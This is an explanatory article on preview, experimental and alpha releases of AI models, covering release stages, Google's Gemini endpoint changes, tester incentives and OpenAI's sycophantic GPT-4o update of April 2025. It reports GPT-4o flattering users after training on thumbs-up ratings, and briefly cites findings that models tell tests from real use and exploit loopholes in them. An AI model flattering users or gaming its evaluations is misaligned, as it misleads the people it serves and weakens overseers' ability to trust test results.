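# Preview, experimental and opt-in alpha releases of AI models

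## The stages between training a model and releasing it to everyone

An early release gives some users access to an AI model before its developer calls it finished. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta give these releases names such as preview, experimental, beta, alpha and early access. They all lead up to general availability, when the developer offers the model to all intended customers as a finished, supported product. Anyone who uses the model before then is an early user, whether they were invited, volunteered or just found it in a menu.

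Models arguably need this period more than ordinary software does. Engineers write a program line by line and can check it against a specification, but training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Nobody can tell from the weights how the model will answer a given request. The developer has to find out by testing it, and its staff can't think of every test. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by Stanford researchers, argues that the teams able to build such models are too few and too alike to imagine every use, or every test that might expose a fault.

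### Where the practice came from

Software companies settled on two rounds of testing long before AI companies began releasing models. In an alpha test, people inside the company try an unfinished program; in a beta test, outside users try a nearly finished one. AI companies borrowed both words but use them loosely, so an "alpha" of a model may well include outside users.

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues a piece of text), in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. It did this because it worried that people would misuse the model to produce deceptive writing in bulk. During that time, its own researchers and outside partners studied the possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, reports that some researchers disputed the decision at the time and that others still recommend the tactic.

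OpenAI used a staged release to keep the full GPT-2 from the public for most of a year, but it opened ChatGPT to almost anyone who made an account, free of charge. It launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", using the term to warn a mass audience to expect mistakes, and asked users to report its faults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a million users within five days. Both kinds of release continue, which is one reason the word "preview" alone is a poor guide to how many people are using a model.

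### From the developer's staff to every customer

A model can pass through eight stages on its way to general availability. Few models go through all eight, and developers often run two or three at once, so the order here is only the usual one.

The first stage is internal use. The developer's employees try the model in their daily work, and the developer learns whether it works at all, where it fails badly, and whether anyone would want it. Employees are unusual testers, though, because they know how such models tend to go wrong and phrase their requests accordingly.

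Testing by outside experts comes next, or at the same time. The developer asks chosen specialists to try to make the model misbehave, a practice known in security as red-teaming. Google's process is the best described, because the company had to explain it to researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, who published its answers in the *Google Transparency Report*. Google pays a small set of independent groups with expertise in fields such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons to test early versions of a model. The groups can turn the safety filters down or off. They design their own methods. Some probe by hand and describe what they notice, while others build automatic tests and report numbers. They write their reports independently of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and also hand over their prompts and the model's replies. Google's staff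 then rate how severe each problem is and pass the findings to the people who train the model. The company learns about particular dangers and gaps in its own tests this way. It does not name the groups or say how many there are.

A trusted tester is a person or organisation the developer picks to use a model before others. The developer may want a bank or a software firm to run the model on its real work. From this, the developer mostly learns practical things, such as whether the model fits into existing systems, how often it gets a routine task wrong, and what customers would pay for.

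An opt-in alpha, by contrast, is a test before launch that people choose to join in order to give direct feedback. Meta started something close to this in September 2026 for new features of Muse, its AI assistant, including an avatar that holds video conversations. Users could join by asking Muse to pass their request to the team, though asking did not guarantee a place. Digital Trends' *Meta's newest AI features aren't here yet* (2026) points out that such an invitation attracts people who are already curious about AI and probably use several assistants. These volunteers can compare products and describe faults clearly, but they poorly represent people who have never used an assistant.

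After that the developer may open the model to the public without calling it finished. A preview is a release, open or restricted, that the developer says may still change before general availability. An experimental release is public and comes with weaker promises, since the developer may swap or remove the model without notice. When anyone can use the model, the developer sees far more requests, including kinds that testers would not have thought of. These stages can overlap within one launch. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in February 2025 Google made an updated Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available, put the cheaper Flash-Lite into public preview, and released 2.0 Pro, its strongest model for coding, as experimental. The same article describes a model named 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental as generally available, so a model's name may not match its release stage.

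An A/B test is the only stage at which users are selected at random. The developer gives the selected users the new version while the rest keep the old one, then compares the two groups. Because the selection is random, a difference in how often people return, complain or press the thumbs-up button probably comes from the model and not from the kind of person using it. The comparison covers only what the developer thought to measure, and OpenAI released a faulty update to its model GPT-4o in 2025 after an A/B test had looked favourable.

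A staged rollout also begins with a small share of users, but the developer chooses them and considers the version finished. The rollout may proceed by subscription, country or language. The developer learns whether its servers can handle the load and whether safeguards that worked for the first group still work for the next. If something breaks, it can stop the rollout before the fault reaches everyone.

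Developers continue to learn about a model after general availability, the last stage. OpenAI, for instance, has a process for reproducing and fixing newly found jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and adding them to its tests for later models.

### How many developers describe their stages

Outsiders often cannot find out which of these stages a given model went through. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information that a developer could make public about its main model. Seven of the 13 disclosed the stages of the model's release, though the other six may stage their releases just as carefully. This is a good result by the standards of the Index, in which companies earned on average 69% of the points for information about release and 15% for the properties of their training data.

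The bar was low, however, and Google got its point for describing its releases in general terms. They may start with internal testing, go on to trusted testers outside the company, and then open to a small portion of users, such as subscribers to Gemini Ultra, its most expensive plan. Google may add countries and languages in phases, checking before each expansion that safeguards work as intended, and it tests further before it lets anyone under 18 use a product. It qualified all of this with "as appropriate". Google did not say in its answer which of these steps Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model under assessment, went through, or for how long. The assessors had given companies a much more exact, invented example answer, with two weeks of internal alpha, a month of closed beta with selected business partners, a public preview with a waiting list, and then general availability once the model met set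 scores on safety tests.

OpenAI also scored the point, and its answer in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is more specific but not entirely reliable. It describes a staged rollout for its "o-series" models, starting with a research preview for early testers, followed by the more expensive ChatGPT plans, developers using the API (the interface that lets other software call the model), the remaining plans, and finally the free plan. The release notes quoted in the same entry match this order for o3-pro, which Pro and Team subscribers received on 10 June 2025 and business and university customers were due to get a week later. They do not match it for o3-mini, which free users got on 31 January 2025, the same day as Pro subscribers, so a company's account of its stages is best read as a description of what it tends to do.

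### Three jobs an early release can do

Developers may release a model early to collect feedback, limit harm, or win attention and customers, and many early releases serve more than one of these purposes. Google, for example, wrote in its developer documentation in late 2024 that it released experimental models to gather feedback, get updates to programmers quickly, and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google".

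Each of the three jobs needs different users. A developer that wants feedback should seek many people who are as different from one another as possible. It is badly placed to choose them itself, because it will tend to invite people whose uses it already understands. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed letting a neutral third party decide who gets early access, so that testing covers a wider range of uses.

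Limiting harm requires keeping the users few and known, and keeping the model on the developer's own computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that the host of a model can still monitor use, cap usage, cut off abusers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model after release. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. Hosting doesn't guarantee that the weights stay private. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

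OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 shows how strictly a developer can limit access to prevent harm, and the drawbacks of doing so. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, reported that only a small group of trusted partners would have the model at first. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*, the US government had approved the 20 partners, and OpenAI had restricted the release at the Trump administration's request. This is a gated preview, which is limited to approved partners because the developer or a government thinks wide access is risky. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the users, businesses and security teams that need them. Twenty organisations can also provide only limited feedback. An outside body helped decide who got access, as the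 Stanford survey had wanted, but the purpose here seems to have been security rather than variety.

Companies talk least about wanting attention and customers, though this motive fits much of what they do. Giving a new model first to the highest-paying subscribers rewards them for paying. A public preview puts a company in the news, and its model in customers' products, weeks or months before the company has to promise that the model will stay the same. *Digital Trends* saw Meta's programme partly as a way for a latecomer to catch up with ChatGPT and Gemini. This motive isn't improper, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) treats business strategy as an ordinary influence on how developers release models, alongside their view of a model's usefulness and risks. But it makes a preview alone weak evidence of caution. Better evidence is who gets access and whether the developer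 could still change its mind.

### Safety tests and the documents that report them

A safety evaluation before release is a set of tests that a developer runs or commissions to find out what harm a model could do. Some tests check behaviour by sending the model requests for forbidden material and counting the share of replies that keep to the rules. Others check ability, such as whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and compare the result with a threshold that the developer has set in advance. Google sets its alert threshold well below the level it considers dangerous so that it has time to react. It also keeps the prompts of its standard safety tests from the team that trains the model, and shares only the general findings, so that the team cannot train the model to the test. OpenAI tried a more realistic method for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Before release, it estimated how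 often the model would misbehave on conversations broadly representative of recent use of an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, with users' identities removed. This method comes close to a preview, but it cannot show what people will ask once they discover that the new model can do something the old one could not.

Such tests have become less dependable as models improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. Developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release. This strengthens the case for watching a model in real use and for keeping the first group of users small.

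Developers report the results in a system card or model card, a document that sets out a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard description to accompany any trained model. Google uses that name, while OpenAI and Anthropic prefer "system card", which suits a document that also covers the filters and other safeguards around the model. Their cards can run to many pages. Google (2025) says its cards are meant to be transparent about how it made a model, how the model works and what it is for. The contents of cards vary a great deal. Wan and colleagues found that they generally leave out basic facts such as the model's size and design, and that only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested their models for risks before release and published adequate results when they released them. Google fell short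 of this with Gemini 2.5 Pro because it published results for the four severe risks in its safety framework, including cyberattacks and weapons, but gave only broad scores for six everyday kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and bad medical advice.

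## What the preview and experimental labels promise, and who is let in

A company that builds a product on an early model needs to know whether the model will still exist and be unchanged next month. Google's Gemini API is a useful example because Google defines its labels in some detail and keeps a dated public log of launches, replacements and shutdowns, so anyone can compare the definitions with what Google later did.

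### Google's four kinds of version

In July 2026 Google sorted the models in its API into stable, preview, latest and experimental versions. A stable version is one specific model that usually doesn't change, and Google recommends it for most production apps, the ones real customers rely on. A preview version is an early model that Google may withdraw at short notice. "Latest" is a name that forwards each request to the newest release of a given type, so a program that asks for gemini-flash-latest gets the most recent Flash model (Google's faster, cheaper line), even if that release is only a preview or an experiment. Google may change or remove access to experimental versions and doesn't promise any notice.

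| Version | Notice before a change | Usage limits | Billing | Production use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | No fixed period; some models have a shutdown date | Ordinary | Ordinary | Recommended |
| Preview | At least two weeks before withdrawal | May be tighter | Usually charged | Allowed |
| Latest | Two weeks, by email, before Google changes the model behind the name | Depends on the model behind the name | Depends on the model behind the name | Depends on the model behind the name |
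| Experimental | None promised | Tighter | No general rule; some have been free | Typically unsuitable |

Limits on how many requests a customer can send can matter as much as the notice period. On 4 April 2025 Google began selling Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, as a preview. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that paying developers could send 2,000 requests a minute with no daily limit, at prices starting at $1.25 per million input tokens (a token is about four characters of text). Google kept the experimental version free, with lower limits. In this case the two labels separated paying customers from non-paying ones and gave little indication of how finished the model was.

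In May 2025, Google changed the label on the Gemini 2.5 models in its consumer app, also called Gemini, from "experimental" to "preview". Google told 9to5Google (2025) that these were "just name changes".

### From "not for production" to "may be used for production"

Google has reversed its advice on whether to build a real product on a preview model in about a year and a half. In early 2025 it hardly distinguished "experimental" from "preview". It described its experimental models as "available in Preview", which under its terms meant they were not for production use, and marked them "Preview" in the menu of AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It could swap one experimental model for another without notice, and it did not guarantee that any of them would become stable.

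By September 2025 the two labels had separate definitions, though they differed little. Google's *Gemini models* warned that models under either label "may not be suitable for production use" and that access could change. The main difference was that Google might charge for a preview. Neither label came with a notice period.

Under Google's July 2026 definition, previews can be used in production and come with at least two weeks' notice. Google kept its warning against production use only for experimental models. One likely reason is that customers who wanted a newer large model had to build on a preview or go to a competitor. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of Google's larger models, was still a preview that July, and the only stable Pro model for general use was Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a year old.

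Two weeks is still not long for a business to change models, because it has to rerun its tests, rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, and check the results with the people who use them. In mid-2025, Google Cloud, the company's service for larger businesses, had a far slower timetable for stable models. It gave the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 17 June 2025, a retirement date exactly one year later.

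### What the contract leaves out

In 2025 the large providers had similar contract terms on who bears the loss if a preview fails. Under its service terms, OpenAI supplied all alpha, preview, early-access and beta features "as is", with no warranty that they would run without errors or ever reach general availability. It also excluded them from its indemnity, the promise to cover certain legal claims against a customer. A company sued over copyright in the output of a finished OpenAI model could ask OpenAI for help, but not if the output came from a beta feature.

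Microsoft's terms for previews on Azure, its cloud service, were blunter. Microsoft excluded previews from its warranty and its service-level agreements, which guarantee that a service will be running for a stated share of the time. It warned that it might not provide customer support for previews, could change or stop them without notice, and might never finish them. It also said previews could have weaker privacy and security protections, and advised customers to keep personal data out of them.

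Anthropic's documentation warned programmers that beta features of its API might disappear or change in ways that broke their software. Programmers must add a marker to their requests to use most of these features, so few people use one by accident. This safeguard is useful because engineers choosing a model from a menu don't see a warning buried in a contract.

A provider's right to use customers' data depended less on the preview label than on whether the customer paid. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised not to train on what business customers sent through their APIs unless the customer agreed. Google promised the same to paying users of the Gemini API, but reserved the right to use non-paying users' requests to improve its products and to let human reviewers read them. Developers who chose the free experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro over the paid preview therefore allowed Google to use their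 requests in these ways.

### The March model that became a May model

In May 2025 Google and its customers disagreed about what a preview's name means. A program chooses a model by putting a name, or endpoint, in each request. On 4 April Google launched a paid preview with the endpoint gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, named for the model's first release on 25 March. On 6 May it released an updated version, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and began using it to answer requests for the March model.

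Google did announce the change, but only on the day it took effect. Kilpatrick (2025), a Google product manager, mentioned it near the end of his post *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, after sections on the model's new skills. He told developers that the March name now pointed to the May version at the same price, so they didn't need to do anything to get the improvement. The notice was easy to miss, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, had already rushed out an update to his software to support the new name before he learned it was unnecessary. He wrote that he was "not a fan" of a dated name that could suddenly lead to a brand new model.

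The most detailed complaint was *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, which a developer posted on Google's forum as H_Express. H_Express acknowledged that Google's documentation allowed it to change or remove a preview without notice, but argued that the documentation did not mention names containing dates, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had taught programmers to expect a dated name to refer to a fixed version. If a name containing "03-25" could lead to a model from May, there was no reason to include the date. H_Express asked Google to bring back the March model or, failing that, to promise that a dated name would always refer to the same model and that only names containing "latest" would switch to new ones.

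Google's documentation gave this reading some support. Earlier that year Google had told programmers that they could leave the date off an experimental model's name to always get the newest version, so a programmer who kept the date could fairly assume they had declined automatic updates. But the same documentation contained the sentence about swapping experimental models without notice, and several people on the forum thought this settled the matter. One pointed out that the March preview had never been a stable model, and another asked what everyone had thought "not for production" meant.

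Some developers said the change did real damage. One said that requests which used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes, because the May model spent far more tokens on hidden reasoning before answering. Those tokens counted towards the maximum length of a reply, so some replies were cut off or never arrived. A developer posted the record of one such request, in which the model had used 8,192 tokens beyond the prompt, exactly the maximum. Another wrote that they would have preferred an outage, because they would have noticed it at once; instead they spent hours looking for a fault in their own code. Developers could have detected the substitution from a field in Google's replies that named the model that had actually answered. A response that one user posted in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* showed the May model answering a request for the March one.

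Researchers who compare models need to be able to repeat their tests, but they usually test previews because the stable versions come later. H_Express reports that the makers of Aider, a coding tool with a well-known ranking of models, found a mistake in the costs they had published for the March model and could not correct it because they could no longer reach that model. Anyone who tested the "03-25" endpoint after 6 May and published the result under that name was unknowingly reporting on a different model.

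The March model was still available elsewhere. Google left the free experimental endpoint, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, unchanged until it paused free access, citing high demand, even though that endpoint came with the weaker promise. It also kept the March preview on Vertex AI, its platform for larger businesses. H_Express and others checked this by sending the same requests to several endpoints, with randomness set to the minimum, and comparing the text, the token counts and the probabilities that the model had assigned to its words. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* reports that the March preview on Vertex matched the experimental March model and differed completely from the May one. Nobody independent appears to have checked these tests, but a match in the probabilities is hard to explain unless the two endpoints were running the same model.

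Google replied formally after eight days, thanking the developers and saying it would take their feedback on dated models into account. A product manager for the Gemini API gave a fuller answer in another thread, *Massive Regression*. The manager explained that Google had released the previews to get developers' feedback early and keep improving the model until it was good enough for general availability. The manager also said Google had learned that it must warn developers before changing anything and would do so from then on. It would publish clear guidelines on the stability of endpoints when the 2.5 models became generally available.

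Google kept the first promise fairly promptly. When it released the next version on 5 June, it gave three weeks' notice that it would redirect the May endpoint on 26 June. The notice caused some confusion, however. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a customer described an email that gave the date as 19 June and did not mention the March endpoint, which the customer believed they were still using.

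Google only partly fulfilled the second promise. The September 2025 definitions had no rule for dated names. By July 2026 Google had made "latest" the name that moves from model to model, as H_Express wanted, but it had not promised that other names would keep pointing to the same model. Many of its newer previews have no date in their names, including gemini-3-pro-preview, which Google also redirected in March 2026.

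### How a preview ends, and how long it lasts

A developer can end a preview by turning it into the finished product, replacing it with another preview, or withdrawing it. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a paid preview for 32 days before the May version replaced it. The 5 June version became the stable, generally available model on 17 June, 12 weeks after the first experimental release.

The version of a model that becomes generally available is not always the one that early users tried. Google put Gemini Omni Flash, a video generator, into preview on 30 June 2026 and declared it generally available on 27 August. The finished version was numbered 1.1 and had several new abilities, including extending an existing video and producing pictures at much higher resolution. Google could learn little about these abilities from preview feedback.

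Google never released Gemini 3 Pro as a finished product. It launched the model as a preview on 18 November 2025 and released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. A week later, it announced that it would shut down the older model on 9 March, 111 days after its launch. That was 11 days' notice, less than the two weeks Google was promising by July. After the shutdown, Google sent any remaining requests for Gemini 3 Pro to the newer preview.

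Withdrawal can be even quicker. Google launched a preview of image generation in Gemini 2.0 Flash on 7 May 2025, and on 11 November it announced in its log that it would shut the model down three days later. Other previews last longer. Google released Veo 3.1, another video generator, as a preview in October 2025 and still listed it as a preview nine months later.

Waiting for the stable version became a less reliable way for customers to avoid surprises during 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on 13 August without a public preview in the API. On 8 October Google declared it obsolete and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the log contains no earlier warning. The stable model had lasted eight weeks, about half as long as Gemini 3 Pro had lasted as a preview. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google also planned to send requests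 for Omni Flash 1.1 to version 1.2 from 3 December 2026, at version 1.2 prices. Much the same practice had angered developers in May 2025. Google was now applying it to models it called finished, though these models' names did not include a date.

Users have also complained that a stable version was worse than its preview. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro's stable release doesn't feel like a finished product*, a customer who had used the model since the spring wrote that the stable version ignored instructions, gave overly short answers and agreed with users who were wrong, while the March preview pushed back. Several people on the forum said much the same. Google had accepted part of the criticism before the stable release, when it said in June 2025 that it had addressed feedback by improving the model's style and structure. 9to5Google (2025) noted that some people had seen declines outside coding since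 the March version.

These reports are anecdotes, and there are good reasons to be cautious about them. People who are happy with an update rarely go to a forum to say so. Someone who has spent weeks adjusting their instructions to one model will probably find any other model worse at first, even if it is better overall. Users also disagreed. One found the June version better than the March one, while another, who used it for legal texts, found it worse than the May version. The most concrete evidence was a public test of how well models remember long stories. H_Express reported that the March model scored about 90% on it at 120,000 tokens, and that the May version did clearly worse. This is one test of one skill, but it suggests that a model can lose an ability between preview and general availability while its average scores go up.

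### Who gets in, and by what route

Who uses a preview depends on how people get access to it, and each route attracts a different group. We can therefore infer little about the users from the preview's label.

The widest form of access is to let everyone in. In early 2025, Google let any user of its API or AI Studio call its experimental models. Most people would still never have come across them, because using an API requires some programming and AI Studio is a website made for developers. A release that is open to all may therefore attract mostly software engineers, who will ask about code far more often than about medical or legal problems.

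A preview offered through a menu or switch in a consumer app reaches a broader public, but only the people who open the menu. Limiting the option to subscribers narrows the group further. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in March 2025 in a drop-down list for people who paid for Gemini Advanced. Subscribers use a model heavily and expect a lot from it, so they are good at finding its limits. They are probably less good at finding what goes wrong when a child or a first-time user types something vague. Fortune reported that Google was soon making the preview widely available to American college students, though it had not yet published its full safety report.

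Charging by use, as Google did in the API from April 2025, brings in companies with real products and many requests. Their complaints about speed, cost and replies that broke off filled the forum in May. A free tier with low limits attracts hobbyists, students and one-time users. They cover more subjects, but each sees too few replies to notice a fault that occurs once in several thousand.

Developers can limit a preview to people who join a waiting list or to users they have approved, who are placed on an allowlist. In May 2024 Google used a waiting list for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could read two million tokens at a time, and opened it to everyone about six weeks later. Waiting lists mostly attract people who already have a use in mind, in this case working with very long documents. In early 2025 Google limited the image and speech features of Gemini 2.0 Flash to approved users.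 Access can also depend on where users live. Google did not offer one of its image previews in a number of countries in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so it could learn little about how people there would use or misuse it in local languages.

Invitation-only access gives the developer the most control and reaches the narrowest group. Some invitation lists are meant to limit risk, like the 20 approved partners for GPT-5.6, but companies also invite people they expect to show the product at its best or whose business they want.

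Users can also be moved into a preview without asking. When Google sent customers from the March model to the May one, they became early users of a version they had not chosen. H_Express guessed that this was the purpose, since too few developers would otherwise have switched and tested it. Names ending in "latest" work the same way, though their users have at least accepted that the model will change. On 21 January 2026 Google pointed gemini-flash-latest at a preview, and everyone whose software used that name became a preview user. An AI company might prefer such people as testers because they are doing ordinary work and didn't sign up out of enthusiasm for new models. But they have not agreed to be testers, and many won't know that they are.

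### Why invited testers may hold back

A developer can end a tester's invitation, and may not invite them to test the next model. Some testers make a living from videos, articles or software that depend on early access, so they have a reason to be polite in public, whatever they say in private. This pressure is hard to measure because nobody has to apply it openly.

The launch of 6 May 2025 shows how invited users' opinions reach the public. Kilpatrick quoted Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes AI programming tools, as saying that the updated model had done better than any other on the company's own tests. Cognition must therefore have had the model before its release. There is no reason to doubt Alberti's sincerity, since the update was aimed at coding, which is Cognition's business. But Google chose whom to ask and which remarks to print, and the announcement did not include the views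 of people who used Gemini for legal texts or long documents, who were complaining on the forum soon afterwards.

The best-known protest by testers was over Sora, OpenAI's video generator. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access put a tool on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, that let any visitor make videos with Sora. In an accompanying open letter, they wrote that OpenAI had invited them as testers and creative partners but was really using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They said hundreds of artists were finding faults and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion, and needed OpenAI's approval before showing anyone what they had made. The group stressed that it objected to how OpenAI was running the programme, not to AI as a tool for art.

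OpenAI shut off all early testers' access to Sora about three hours after the tool appeared. It replied that taking part was voluntary, that artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool, and that hundreds of artists had helped it decide on new features and safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate. A voluntary programme can still reward people who are positive about the tool, and the protesters were a small part of the artists who had access, so others may have been content. The artists' complaint about approval matters most to anyone who wants to learn from early users. If OpenAI could refuse to let an artist publish a clip, then before Sora's launch in December the public saw only clips that OpenAI was happy to show, and nobody outside could tell how many attempts had failed.

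## How early feedback becomes a decision to launch

A developer has to use early users' reactions to decide whether to launch the model, change it or hold it back. Some reactions are easy to count, while others need a person to read and interpret them. The decision can depend on which kind the company trusts more.

### What developers collect

Ratings are the easiest kind of feedback to give. ChatGPT, for instance, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies. Because clicking is so easy, OpenAI receives a great many ratings, but it can't tell from a click what the user liked or disliked.

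A developer can also show someone two replies to the same request and ask which is better. This is fairer than comparing ratings from different conversations, where the requests differ. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of these pairs and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

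Developers can collect usage data without asking users for anything, by recording how often they come back and how long they stay. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and traces how the company came to rely on such records. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial, because until then what mattered was whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

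Users give reasons in written reports that clicks don't provide, but someone has to read the reports and decide whether a few strange messages form a pattern. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a surge of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman passed them on to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

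A developer can turn written complaints into a test if users can recognise the fault. In May 2026 OpenAI tried a new default ChatGPT model on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in these conversations, by OpenAI's count. This is a good use of feedback because users identify the hard cases and the developer checks the facts separately to see whether the model has improved.

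Finally, the company can draw on the impressions of its own experts, who spend hours talking to a new model before its release. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". They can catch problems that nobody thought to measure. But an expert who dislikes something about the model may struggle to say exactly what, and has no measurement to set against favourable test results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

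OpenAI had to choose between these kinds of evidence in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, describes the choice in unusual detail. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since the model's launch in May 2024, each combining many small changes that it had tested separately. It trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a request, a set of scoring rules called reward signals rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reward correct answers, others safe ones, and others replies that users like. The result depends heavily on how much weight the company gives each signal.

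For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

The finished candidate then went through four kinds of review:

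- Offline evaluations, in which OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Hands-on testing by staff who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track its progress over time.
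- A small A/B test, which compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

The offline results and the A/B test generally looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI had made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. Four employees told them that one version, which became known inside the company as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

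The hands-on testers were less happy, and OpenAI says some of them felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". Its launch checks did not test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. A week later, it wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

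The two accounts differ over how specific the early concerns were. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts are open to doubt, because OpenAI had an interest in playing down the warning and some of the employees spoke anonymously. If the employees are right, though, some OpenAI staff correctly identified the fault before the launch and were overruled.

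OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched the early reactions over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Users were posting examples of absurd praise, such as ChatGPT saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, as a quick, partial fix. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

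The previous version was also sycophantic, though less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to an update from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. By then the public had been using GG for about a month without any comparable outcry.

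### Why approval could not reveal flattery

When a user describes a weak business plan, one version of a model might point out that the costs exceed the likely sales, while another calls the plan bold and promising. Many people will give the second reply a thumbs-up. An A/B test would then accurately record which reply they preferred, but that preference wouldn't prove that the reply was good for them.

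Random selection lets the developer be fairly sure that the new version caused the higher ratings, but it doesn't show whether users were responding to better advice or more praise. A larger test would not have helped either, because it would have measured more precisely how much people liked HH, and OpenAI already knew that they liked it.

Another weakness was that OpenAI judged the April update by thumbs-up clicks, which it had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to win clicks by flattery would do well on that test. Side-by-side preferences and return visits are different measures, but flattery may raise them too, so their agreement with the clicks was weaker confirmation than it looked.

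The test was also poorly suited to detecting harm that develops slowly. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise that is pleasant on the first day can be isolating after a month. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But a company that treats frequent return as a success will count these people as successes, even though they may be the users at greatest risk.

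Users liked the update in the A/B test, but the public rejected it within two days of launch. OpenAI was hearing from different people, who were doing different things. In the test, ordinary users clicked buttons or kept chatting, and few can have known that they had a new version. After launch, the loudest complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", who wrote about what they saw and posted examples. Comparing these examples probably helped them recognize the problem. One person who hears that their idea is brilliant may believe it, but they will start to doubt it when hundreds of strangers show that their ideas, including some deliberately silly ones, got the same praise. Both results may have been accurate, since a few thousand people can post angry complaints while millions of others are content.

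OpenAI could have found the fault before launch with a test that did not depend on anyone's approval. For example, a developer can ask a model the same factual questions twice, with the user claiming opposite opinions, and count how often the answers change to match. Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and some experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were astounded that OpenAI had none. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding such tests to its launch checks.

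### What OpenAI promised, and whether volunteers would have helped

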